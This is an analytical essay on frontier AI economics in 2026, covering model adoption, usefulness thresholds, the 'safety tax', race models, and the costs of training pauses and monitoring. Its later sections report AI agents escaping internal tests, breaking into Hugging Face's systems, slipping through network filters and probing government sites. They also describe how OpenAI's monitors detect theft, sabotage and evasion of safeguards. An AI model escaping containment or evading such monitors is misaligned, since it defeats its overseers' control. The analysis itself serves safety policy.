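Most of Ramp's customers didn't choose Fable. They may have had few tasks that Fable could do and cheaper models couldn't, or they may have had such tasks but disliked the price or terms. Analysts and investors who spoke to Hammond mentioned both explanations. Miles Clements of Accel, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, told him that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier."

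How much the price matters depends on how large a lead Fable has on a particular job. A success instead of a failure is worth V + L to the buyer, the value of a correct job plus the cost of a failed one. By Artificial Analysis' figures, Fable costs about $2 more per task than Sol. If Fable succeeds one percentage point more often, it's worth the extra $2 only when V + L is more than about $200. If its lead is 15 points, as on SWE-Bench Pro, V + L has to be only about $14. (OpenAI estimated that Sol cost about half as much as Fable, not a third, which would halve both figures.)

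Many programming jobs are worth far more than $14. If firms had seen a lead of 15 points on their own code, the price shouldn't have put many of them off. So the low uptake suggests most of them saw a much smaller lead, or none. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who uses both labs' tools, leaned towards Sol for everyday work because it was efficient and easy to get. He considered it nearly as capable as Fable.

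The jobs that need a model like Fable may also be valuable but rare. Anthropic says Fable's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. In its main example, Stripe used Fable to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken a team more than two months. Few companies have a job like that every week. A company could use Fable for all its hardest work, be very happy with it, and still buy 94% of its Claude tokens from cheaper models.

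Anthropic's next release offers some evidence on price and terms. *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from late July, describes a model that comes close to Fable at half the price. On one coding test, it scored within 0.5% of Fable at half the cost per task. Unlike Fable, it had no data-retention requirement, and Anthropic expected its cybersecurity safeguards to interrupt users about 85% less often. Within a month, businesses on Ramp were spending more on Opus 5 than on Fable.

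Buyers liked getting nearly the same ability on better terms. But Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, so even a firm with no difficult tasks had good reason to upgrade. A rise in total use or spending after the cheaper model arrived would be a better sign of unmet need. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows little sign of such a rise. Among the top 1% of firms, median spending per employee fell by 9.7% in August. Most of the growth in tokens came from mid-range models, and some companies made those models the default because they were good enough and cheaper. August is a holiday month and prices were falling, so this is only weak evidence that firms lacked difficult tasks.

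Other problems with the launch probably mattered too. A company might reasonably hesitate to rely on a model that the government had just taken off the market, though Hammond's sources thought this had become a secondary concern by August. Ramp's economist also blamed the data-retention rule. The safeguards can't have affected many people directly, since Anthropic said they passed requests to Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions.

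Anthropic also kept changing how subscribers could use Fable. Because it was short of computing power, it originally planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge extra. After Sol came out, it extended the offer, and on July 20 it made Fable a permanent part of its more expensive plans, with a usage limit. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought competition from Sol had made the original plan untenable. Few people would pay $100 or $200 a month for a subscription without Anthropic's best model when OpenAI's included a similar one.

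This episode is evidence against the idea that a small lead lets a lab charge a high price for long. Fable had the market to itself for only a short time in June and the eight days between its return and Sol's general release. Even if only Fable had crossed a usefulness threshold, Anthropic could have earned a large premium in that time only if customers had adopted the model almost immediately.

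### What the pair can settle

Fable's reception rules out the strongest version of the threshold argument, that the most capable model wins most of the market regardless of price. Thresholds may still matter, since Sol may have crossed the same ones as Fable at a lower price. The July figures show that most businesses wouldn't pay double for a fairly small and uncertain gain. That doesn't establish Ramp's claim that Fable's price is an upper limit on what businesses would pay for AI.

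The two releases are hard to interpret because their prices moved in opposite directions. Opus 4.5 was better and cheaper than its predecessor, while Fable was better and more expensive. Even without thresholds, if buyers simply preferred good value, we would expect Opus 4.5 to sell well and Fable to sell poorly. Only the reports of a sudden change in what agents could do and the faster growth at Shopify point specifically to a threshold.

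Dozens of other releases led to neither a notable surge in use nor a notable disappointment, so we can't tell from two memorable ones how often a small improvement matters. A fairer test would compare the size of the improvement in every frontier release over several years with the growth in use that followed, adjusting for price.

Anthropic has since changed Fable's terms and price at different times, which could help separate their effects. In September it released Fable 5.1 with new privacy safeguards for businesses and the same base price, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. In November it cut the price by 20% with Fable 5.2. If Fable's share of spending rose mostly in September, that would suggest the terms had put buyers off, while a rise mostly in November would suggest the price had. However, both versions were also more capable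 than Fable 5, and OpenAI had released new models by then.

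## How large a safety tax a leader can afford

A safety measure can cost a lab money on every job, make its model less reliable, or delay a release. People who write about AI races usually focus on money and delay. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the safety tax as "a computational and temporal burden". In the race model of *To regulate or not* (2019), developers who act safely progress more slowly and pay a cost that others avoid. Lost reliability matters at least as much near a usefulness threshold, where a small drop can make a model worthless to a buyer.

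The safety tax a lab can afford is the largest one, in any of these forms, that still leaves it with the customers and income it needs to stay ahead.

### Money, accuracy and months

In the pricing example, the leader has 99.5% accuracy and makes a profit of $14.92 per job while its rival is below the threshold. It can spend up to that much per job on safety without making a loss. This is more than seven times the $2 it costs to run its model, so the leader could easily pay for a second model of the same size to review all the work. The limit falls to $9.27 once a rival with 99.4% accuracy sells at cost, and to zero once the rival reaches 99.5%.

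Some safety costs don't depend on the number of jobs. If a lab spends $6 million testing a model before release, the tests cost $2 per job over 3 million jobs, but 20 cents per job over 30 million. A lab that wins most of the market therefore pays less per job for the same tests, which supports the threshold argument.

Safety training might instead make the model slightly less accurate at each step. A leader with no rival above the threshold covers its running cost if its per-step accuracy stays above about 99.33%. A rival with 99.4% accuracy raises that minimum to 99.4%. In both cases, each hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy lost costs the leader roughly 90 cents of profit per job.

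Safeguards that block some requests also make a model less reliable, and stopping a job partway through is much more costly than refusing it at the outset. If a safeguard refuses 10% of jobs at the outset, a leader without a rival loses 10% of its profit, or $1.49 per job on average. If it instead stops 10% of jobs partway through, the buyer still pays for checking and for the failure, so the model is worth $9.69 less per job. That is more than its entire lead over the 99.4% rival.

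Suppose the leader is three months ahead, buyers have a million jobs a month, and no rival is above the threshold until one matches the leader. The leader earns $14.9 million a month, or $44.8 million over the three months. If it delays release by two months for testing, it gives up $29.8 million. If it delays by three months, the rival arrives on the same day and the leader earns nothing from its lead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same concern, that a lab that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. Real leads can be very short. Fable 5 had eight days before GPT-5.6 Sol went on general sale, so even a two-week test would have used up its lead.

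Testing a finished model sets a lab back less than pausing research for the same time. If a lab with a three-month lead keeps working on its next model during a month of tests, it will still be three months ahead when it finishes that model. If it stops all research for a month with each new model and its rival doesn't, its lead shrinks to two months, then one, then none.

### A cliff or a slope?

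The leader in these examples can keep its customers by cutting its price as its model gets worse, so its profit falls steadily. Real labs have less freedom to do this because they use one list of token prices for many kinds of work. Suppose the leader's list price comes to $10 for the 100-step job. A buyer then needs an accuracy of at least 99.43% to come out ahead. The table shows the leader's profit for each job in the market as its model's accuracy falls. In the last column, buyers' thresholds at the $10 price are spread evenly between 99.2% and 99.6%.

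| Leader's accuracy per step | No rival above the threshold, price adjusts | 99.4% rival, price adjusts | No such rival, $10 price, identical buyers | No such rival, $10 price, varied buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | $14.92 | $9.27 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 99.45% | $10.17 | $4.52 | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| 99.4% | $5.65 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |
| 99.3% | $0 | $0 | $0 | $2.00 |

With identical buyers and a fixed price, the leader can give up 0.07 points of accuracy without losing any customers, but giving up another 0.01 would drive them all away. A lab that is comfortably above its buyers' threshold can therefore trade some performance for safety and keep those buyers. But it has to know where the threshold is, and the buyers themselves may not know.

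When customers' thresholds vary, the leader loses some customers with any drop in accuracy, but no small drop is ruinous. If its accuracy falls from 99.5% to 99.4%, it loses a third of its customers. The OpenRouter data suggest that thresholds vary widely, so most labs are probably in roughly this position.

A lab that doesn't know its buyers' thresholds takes less risk by adding running costs than by giving up accuracy. If the leader spends $1 per job on safety and keeps its price at $10, its profit on each sale falls from $8 to $7, but no customer has a reason to leave.

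### Paying for the next model as well

A leader that spent all of its profit on safety, as the calculation has allowed so far, would have no money left to train its next model and would soon lose its lead. If the leader spent four times as much on computing for future models as on serving customers, roughly Anthropic's ratio by Kahn's figures, its next model would cost $24 million, or $8 for each of the 3 million jobs it does during its three-month lead.

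The next table shows the largest tax the leader can bear with and without this expense. Each row assumes that the tax takes only one form and that the leader can adjust its price.

| Form of the tax | No rival above the threshold | 99.4% rival |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running cost per job | $14.92 | $9.27 |
| After paying for the next model | $6.92 | $1.27 |
| Lowest accuracy per step | 99.33% | 99.4% |
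| After paying for the next model | 99.43% | 99.49% |
| Longest delay | 3 months | 3 months |
| After paying for the next model | 1.4 months | 12 days |

The rival reduces the leader's profit by 38%, but it reduces the affordable safety tax by 82% if the leader also has to pay for its next model. So a lab can look very profitable on each sale and still be unable to pay for much safety. If the rival's accuracy were 99.45%, the leader would earn only $4.75 per job and couldn't pay for its next model even if it spent nothing on safety.

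A lab with patient investors can spend more than it earns, so these aren't hard limits. The leader might also train a cheaper model next time, at the risk of losing its lead. But the safety tax it can afford depends on how much money is left after training, and labs set their training budgets partly in response to each other.

### Why a bigger prize can mean less safety

Profit can pay for safety, but it also gives labs a reason to race. Suppose two labs expect to finish a model at about the same time, and whichever is first will earn the $44.8 million. If skipping a safety test raises a lab's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, it raises the lab's expected earnings by about $9 million. Doubling the prize would double that gain. The winner would also have more money for safety, but it would receive that money after deciding whether to skip the test.

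*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives an early formal model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

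A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e, the "enmity", runs from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that finds losing as bad as a disaster. If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level of

lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, it chooses 0.6. The second team could win only by reducing its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth half of 0.6, which is also 0.3, so the second team has no reason to cut corners. If the leader chose to be any safer, the second team would.

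With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3. Enmity in the formula is how much a team loses when a rival wins, so a winner-take-most market would raise it even among friendly labs. Such a market would therefore give every lab more reason to neglect safety before anyone has won, although the winner would then have more money to spend on it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can be dangerous, because a leader who can see that a rival is close has to take less care to stay ahead. For two teams with an enmity of 1, and a range of capability four times as wide as the range of safety, their formulas give a 0% chance of disaster if neither team knows either team's capability, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if both know both capabilities.

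In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, added luck. Their model is about two states developing a military technology, but its "decisiveness" parameter, m, corresponds closely to the threshold argument. If one side's score is higher by an amount d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

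where e is now the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins 52% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 10, and 99% if m is 50. A market in which all buyers have nearly the same threshold would have a high m, because a small lead there wins nearly all the customers. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. They also found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, since sides that discover they are far apart compete less.

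*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of a commercial prize that a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier. In the model, three labs divide their computing among capabilities research, safety and serving customers, with safety fixed at 5%. A catastrophe caused by any lab ruins all three. Each lab would bear a third of the industry's loss, so it counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The table shows what happens as the prize becomes a larger part of the industry's total value.

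| Prize as a share of the industry's value | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

Gan fitted the middle row to a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the figures aren't estimates of the real risk, and their direction is more informative than their size. The model also gives labs no income from customers, so it includes the incentive to race but not the money that would pay for safety. A model with both could produce the same result or the opposite one.

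In Gan's model, one careful lab doesn't achieve much by itself. If it cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction when all three labs are bound by the same rule. Labs also respond to safety gains by going faster, which cancels some of the benefit. When Gan made all three spend 25% of their computing on safety, they raised their capability research to 75%, and the risk fell only to 54%.

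A common rule has another advantage in the pricing example. If both labs have to spend the same amount per job on safety, the leader can pass the cost on to its buyers, as it can with a rise in chip prices. With a 99.4% rival, a shared cost of up to $5.65 per job leaves the leader's profit unchanged. A lab that could afford only $1.27 by itself could afford more than four times as much if its rival had to pay too.

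### How the size of the lead matters

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, every increase in the leader's advantage makes the leader safer, up to the point of complete safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy computing and split it between performance, which improves their odds of winning, and safety. In this model, however, a small discount on one lab's computing can make a disaster more likely, because the lab puts much of the benefit into performance. If the discount is big enough, the rival can no longer compete, and the favoured lab can be very safe.

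A lead won by crossing a usefulness threshold might work like that discount, since it gives the lab more money for computing. If so, a lab slightly ahead of its rival might be more dangerous than one level with it, and a lead of a few benchmark points wouldn't be enough to make the lab careful.

A lab's rivals also react to its lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, finds that a state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't deploy a risky technology unless it catches up. A highly hostile state that is slightly behind will cut corners on safety, because that is its only chance of winning. In that case, the risk falls when it catches up. So the leader may be able to bear a large safety tax while the lab in second place makes the race dangerous.

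Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose it more often than players who were ahead, and players tended to copy an opponent's unsafe choice.

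The result on race position is fragile, though. The study's preregistered hypotheses, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, both failed, and the researchers looked at position only afterwards. In their fullest analyses, being ahead had a statistically significant effect in one version (p = 0.048) but not the other (p = 0.113). The effect applied when both players had just chosen safely. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless lab could harm everyone.

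Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when a leader would choose to give up its lead for the sake of safety. Two firms advance their capabilities at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, holding back is stable, but racing at full speed forever is not. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

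When holding back is stable, the leader may first race some distance beyond what is safe, then stop until safety research or its rival catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much by waiting. If the rival would carry on racing regardless, a pause may just give up the lead. In one of the paper's examples, the leader earns about 1.5% more by racing than by slowing down until its rival catches up. The more sharply a firm's profit rises with its own capability, the greater the danger usually has to be before the firms hold back, which again counts against thresholds as a source of safety.

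Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer before deploying them, because a firm can build a lead before its rival responds. Long private testing could therefore have the side effect of weakening restraint unless labs disclose what they are testing.

How much a lead helps safety also depends on how the lab gained it. If a lab gains three months by speeding up its own research and spends them all on safety, it releases a dangerous new kind of model on the same date as it would have without the speedup. If it leads because its rival slowed down, spending the three months on safety delays the release by three months. Faster progress by the leader can also push rivals to speed up, or show them which methods work. Profits from crossing a threshold mostly pay for faster research, so they tend to produce the less helpful kind of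 lead. The lab still gets extra time to study the finished model before anyone releases one like it, and that time may be more useful than the same number of months earlier on.

### How the tax changes as models improve

The examples have assumed a constant safety tax, but it could rise or fall as AI becomes more capable. The essay *safety tax functions* suggests plotting how much a developer needs to invest in safety, relative to capabilities, at each level of capability. Some problems are "once-and-done", so the tax becomes small once someone has solved them. Fire-resistant materials, for example, work in much larger buildings than their inventors had in mind. Other problems are ongoing, like computer security, where each new system creates new weaknesses. Many are a mixture, with a large problem to solve once and a small amount of work that continues forever.

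According to the essay, the tax will probably start low, because weak technology does little harm, then peak, then settle at a steady level when nothing important is left to discover. The essay tentatively ranks the height of the peak as the most important factor in whether developers can pay, followed by how suddenly the peak arrives, how long it lasts, and where the tax settles. If safety never costs more than 0.1% of what developers spend on capabilities, paying should be fairly easy. If it ever costs 1,000 times as much, developers would have to coordinate very closely. The required tax also depends on how much risk people will accept, so each level of risk has its own curve.

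A high peak in safety costs is a problem even for a lab that can afford the average. Suppose the leader has no rival above the threshold and has $6.92 per job left after paying for its next model. If safety costs $5 per job for every model, the leader can always pay. If safety instead costs $1 per job for nine models and $41 for the tenth, the average is still $5, but to pay for the tenth model's safety the leader would need to have saved all the money left over from six earlier models. A competitive lab would more likely have spent that money on training.

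The safety tax for AI may peak when systems are somewhat, but not vastly, more capable than people. Weaker systems have fewer ways to cause a global catastrophe. By the time much stronger systems exist, earlier ones may have helped work out how to make them safe. Between those stages, AI might speed up capability research more than safety research, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. This is speculative, but if it's right, the tax would be highest when a research lead is most valuable and labs are least willing to give it up. If AI instead became good at safety research first, the peak would be lower.

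Growth alone may also raise the tax. In the formula that Jensen and colleagues use, a given level of safety can take more computing as performance improves. Suppose performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing used for them, but a 1% gain in performance makes the odds of avoiding disaster 1.5% worse. A lab that quadruples its computing for both then has about 29% worse odds. To stay equally safe as it grows, it has to use an increasing share of its computing for safety.

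### Spending most on the riskiest tasks

A lab doesn't have to treat every task with the same care. Suppose 1% of tasks could lead to a catastrophe, and the lab handles them at 20 times the normal cost, perhaps with several independent monitors and a slower, more thoroughly tested model. The average cost per task is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

times what it was, an increase of 19%. On the 100-step job that is 38 cents, which even the leader with a 99.4% rival could afford after paying for its next model. Treating every job this way would add $38, far more than any leader in the examples earns. Very expensive safety methods could therefore be practical if labs need them for only a few tasks.

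The calculation assumes that the lab knows which tasks are the dangerous 1%. In practice it would need a filter, which would miss some dangerous tasks and flag many harmless ones. The table shows the extra cost of handling every flagged task at 20 times the normal cost.

| How the lab picks out dangerous tasks | Share of tasks it treats as dangerous | Extra cost per job |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 1% | $0.38 |
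| Catches 90% of them, flags 5% of harmless tasks | 5.9% | $2.22 |
| Catches 99% of them, flags 30% of harmless tasks | 30.7% | $11.66 |
| No filter, so it treats all tasks as dangerous | 100% | $38.00 |

Nearly all of the cost in the middle rows comes from false alarms. The second filter is too expensive for a leader that has a rival at 99.4% and must fund its next model. The third is affordable only for a leader that has no rival above the threshold and doesn't have to fund its next model.

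Sometimes no filter could identify the risky tasks in advance. An attacker can split the work into requests that each look harmless. An agent may come across a password during a routine job. A model with harmful goals of its own could wait for a task that nobody is watching closely. Some of the worst dangers may arise outside customers' tasks, for example if a model escapes during training or someone steals its parameters.

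Labs and their customers can get around part of this by restricting what agents can do instead of trying to predict their behavior. A company gives only a few employees access to its bank account, and other staff have to send them requests. Similarly, only a few expensive, carefully monitored agents might have permission to move money, change security settings or train new models. A cheap agent that turned out to be dangerous would then have to get its request past one of them.

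If the lab charges the full $40 for a risky job, a buyer who would pay at most $16.92 won't buy, and may take the job to a less careful lab. If the lab instead spreads the cost of the special treatment over all its customers, its ordinary jobs become more expensive to provide than its rival's.

### When safety pays for itself

Some safety measures make a model more useful, so the tax is negative. Jensen and colleagues allow for this in their formula and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they weren't safe.

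Suppose the leader installs a monitor to stop harmful actions during the 100-step job, and the monitor also catches half of the model's ordinary mistakes in time to retry them. The earlier table of tests and retries shows that this would raise the value of the 99.5% model from $16.92 to $44.41 per job. If its rival had no such monitor, the leader would gain by installing one that cost less than $27.49 per job, even if it cared nothing about safety.

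If a 99.4% rival installed the same monitor, however, the leader's advantage would shrink to $6.15 per job, below the $9.27 it had when neither lab used one. Most of the benefit would go to buyers. This would give the leader a commercial reason to keep the method secret, though everyone would be safer if both labs used it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* studies who pays for safety when one lab supplies a model to several competing firms and those firms bear the cost of the model's accidents. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that could give customers bad legal advice. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs than its competitors. The lab may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its customers save.

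That analysis covers lower-impact errors and explicitly leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers, because it loses customers over each one. It has much less reason to pay for a chatbot that is slightly less likely to help someone make a biological weapon, since almost all of the harm would fall on other people.

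## What safety measures have cost the leading labs

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training for safety reasons and put computing power and engineers into new safeguards. They have said how long some of these measures lasted, but not how much money they lost, so outsiders have to infer the losses from dates, sales and test scores.

| Safety measure | Published size | Evidence of a commercial cost |
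|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Two weeks for some training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI claims a great cost but gives no amount, and its sales kept growing |
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days and one abandoned training run | OpenAI claims a competitive cost, but its share of business customers held steady |
| Anthropic's summer pause | "Several weeks" | Growth slowed that quarter, but there were other likely causes |
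| Restricted sale of Claude Mythos Preview | About two months | Perhaps a few hundred million dollars, on rough assumptions |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own models | About 20% of the computing it monitors | OpenAI pays, and customers don't |
| Fable 5's data-retention rule | 30 days | It put off some buyers, but may not be a safety measure |

### The training pauses

In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. In response, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, attributes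 "great cost and delays to frontier research" to the new security standards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at that point, so some research was delayed by more than two weeks.

The next product was delayed for less time. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on August 10 that OpenAI had delayed its Astra model. GPT-6 Astra went on sale on September 3, just over two weeks after OpenAI announced the pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the pause would affect later releases.

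The September pause followed another escape. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that on September 20 an agent doing a search task found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. ChatGPT and the API kept running. OpenAI decided not to restart the training run where the escape happened, so it lost some computing work as well as 11 days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

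Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after similar incidents, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). It had also been moving about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Even if each engineer cost $1 million a year, the total would be about half a percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the first half of 2026. The products they would otherwise have built could be worth more than that.

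OpenAI and Anthropic both lost some weeks of training in the summer of 2026, so neither necessarily fell behind the other. Before Anthropic disclosed its pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's decision could put the two labs on different release schedules, because Anthropic had just said it didn't need to slow down.

### How much of a lead does a pause use up?

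The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one measure of ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that no later model had led for much more than three months. The table compares several gaps with the total length of OpenAI's two pauses, 25 days.

| Gap | Length | Share that 25 days would use up |
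|---|---|---|
| Longest lead by any model since GPT-4 | A little over 3 months | About a quarter |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, average since January 2026 | 4 months | About a fifth |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones in cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months | About an eighth |
| Chinese models behind US ones, average since 2023 | 7 months | About an eighth |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in September that the US can't pause because China won't. Epoch AI has never measured a gap of less than four months, so pauses of a few weeks probably wouldn't have let Chinese labs catch up, though a pause of half a year might have.

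The index can also be used to estimate roughly how much progress a lab loses by pausing. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, or about one point every 25 days. Progress may have been faster in 2026. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been an average of four months and 8 points behind this year, which would mean a rate of 24 points a year, or 1.6 points in 25 days. For comparison, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

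A point or two could still matter between OpenAI and Anthropic because they are so close. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied for first place. Parekh's scoreboard also gave the two labs equal scores in late November. Other labs aren't far behind. Stanford HAI (2026) found four companies within 25 rating points of each other in March. Anthropic, in first place, led OpenAI, in fourth, by 22 points, which means people would have preferred Anthropic's answers only about 53% of the time.

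OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only eight days after Anthropic's Fable 5.2. If the September pause delayed GPT-6.2 Astra by the full 11 days, OpenAI would otherwise have been first by three days. But the pause may have delayed a later model instead, and a three-day lead wouldn't have been worth much anyway.

Google might have gained more than either of them. Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini was closer to the frontier in October than at any time since February. One would expect that if Google kept training while its two main rivals paused, but one point of lost progress is probably too little to explain the narrower gap.

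### Did OpenAI lose customers?

The share of firms paying OpenAI barely changed from July to October. The Ukrainian article *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), which uses Ramp's data, reports just under 40% of firms paying OpenAI in July and almost 44% paying Anthropic. Ramp's later figures put OpenAI at 40.6% in both September and October. But a firm can spend less and still count as a customer, so revenue is a better test.

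OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included the August pause and most of the September one. Reports disagree about whether it kept growing after that. EconoTimes put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of both September and November, while Parekh's late-November scoreboard puts it at about $70 billion, which would mean growth continued. If revenue did stall, the pauses could have contributed by delaying new models, but an 11-day delay could explain only a small part of it, and both labs were cutting prices at the time.

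OpenAI's annualized revenue grew by roughly $20 billion in the third quarter, from about $30 billion to about $50 billion. On the deliberately pessimistic assumption that a two-week pause delayed all of this growth by two weeks, annualized revenue would have been about $3 billion lower throughout the quarter, a loss of about $750 million in sales. The real loss was probably much smaller because existing products stayed on sale and GPT-6 Astra came out in early September.

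OpenAI also had more demand than it could serve. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that by September 11 the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power. A lab in that position can recover part of the cost of a training pause if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

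### Keeping a model off the market

A lab can also restrict who may use a finished model. In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities by itself. It gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws before the public got access. Anthropic's next frontier model on general sale, Fable 5, came out on June 9, about two months later.

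Fable 5's sales allow a rough estimate of the revenue Anthropic gave up by keeping Mythos Preview off general sale. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was about $11.5 billion. If Mythos Preview had been generally available for two months of that quarter and had earned the 11.4% share of spending that Fable had on Ramp in July, it would have brought in almost $900 million. Much of that would have replaced sales of older models. If every customer had switched from a model at half the price and bought the same number of tokens, Anthropic would have gained only about $430 million. Anthropic was also short of computing power, and might have had to turn away other work to serve the new model.

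That is a small sum for a company whose run-rate revenue grew by about 40% a month that spring. Mythos Preview may also have been more popular than Fable, which had a strong rival within weeks of its launch.

The restriction seems to have given defenders a useful head start. Epoch AI counted about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that 21 organisations disclosed in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. Four months after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI found it couldn't rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra, which its safety framework defines as the ability to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems without human help. By October, the best open-weight model was about as good at cybersecurity as the best closed model had been around April. If a lab restricted such a model for a year, attackers might therefore have something similar after about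 six months, but the lab would lose sales for the whole year.

As with testing a finished model, the lab can keep working on the next one in the meantime.

### Monitors and filters

OpenAI's estimate for its new monitoring system is the clearest measurement of a running cost. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators read the model's reasoning and actions, then alert staff to signs of theft, sabotage or attempts to evade safeguards. For the most serious kind of alarm, OpenAI expects staff to stop the job unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

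The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, so monitoring everything reduces the work a fixed number of chips can do by about 17%. OpenAI requires the system for reinforcement learning and for evaluations with tools, on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra.

The total cost depends on how much of OpenAI's computing the system monitors, which the company hasn't disclosed, according to The Next Web. For a sense of scale, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models in the first half of 2026. If a lab spent that much and half of it went to work that needed monitoring, the monitors would add almost $1 billion in six months. That would be a substantial safety tax, but a lab with Anthropic's revenue could afford it.

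OpenAI says it won't pass this cost on to customers, because the cost comes from internal research. Competition might have stopped OpenAI from doing so anyway. If the same monitoring covered customers' work, it would add 40 cents to the $2 running cost of the 100-step job, which even a leader with a close rival could afford.

Filters on customers' requests cost a lab sales mainly when they block legitimate work. Fable 5's safeguards sent requests to Opus 4.8 instead in fewer than 5% of sessions, and did so wrongly in even fewer, since some of those requests must have been dangerous. Customers whose requests are redirected still get an answer, though usually a somewhat worse one.

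If cybersecurity safeguards caused all of these interventions, the 85% cut that Anthropic expected with Opus 5 would leave interventions in fewer than 0.75% of sessions. But they would affect some customers much more than others. A filter might block much of a security company's ordinary work, while an accountant never notices it. Offering Mythos to approved organisations lets Anthropic keep some of the customers that its filters would otherwise drive away.

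### Who required Fable 5's data-retention rule?

Anthropic told Fable 5's customers that it had to keep their data for 30 days. A bank or hospital that had promised its clients stricter privacy might have been unable to use the model, however reliable it was. In a post that Сизов quotes, Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, blamed disappointing adoption on the price and on data-retention requirements "set by regulators", but named no regulator and gave no reason for the rule. Сизов thinks Kharazian's explanation may be too simple, since Anthropic designed Fable for a narrower set of uses than an ordinary chatbot.

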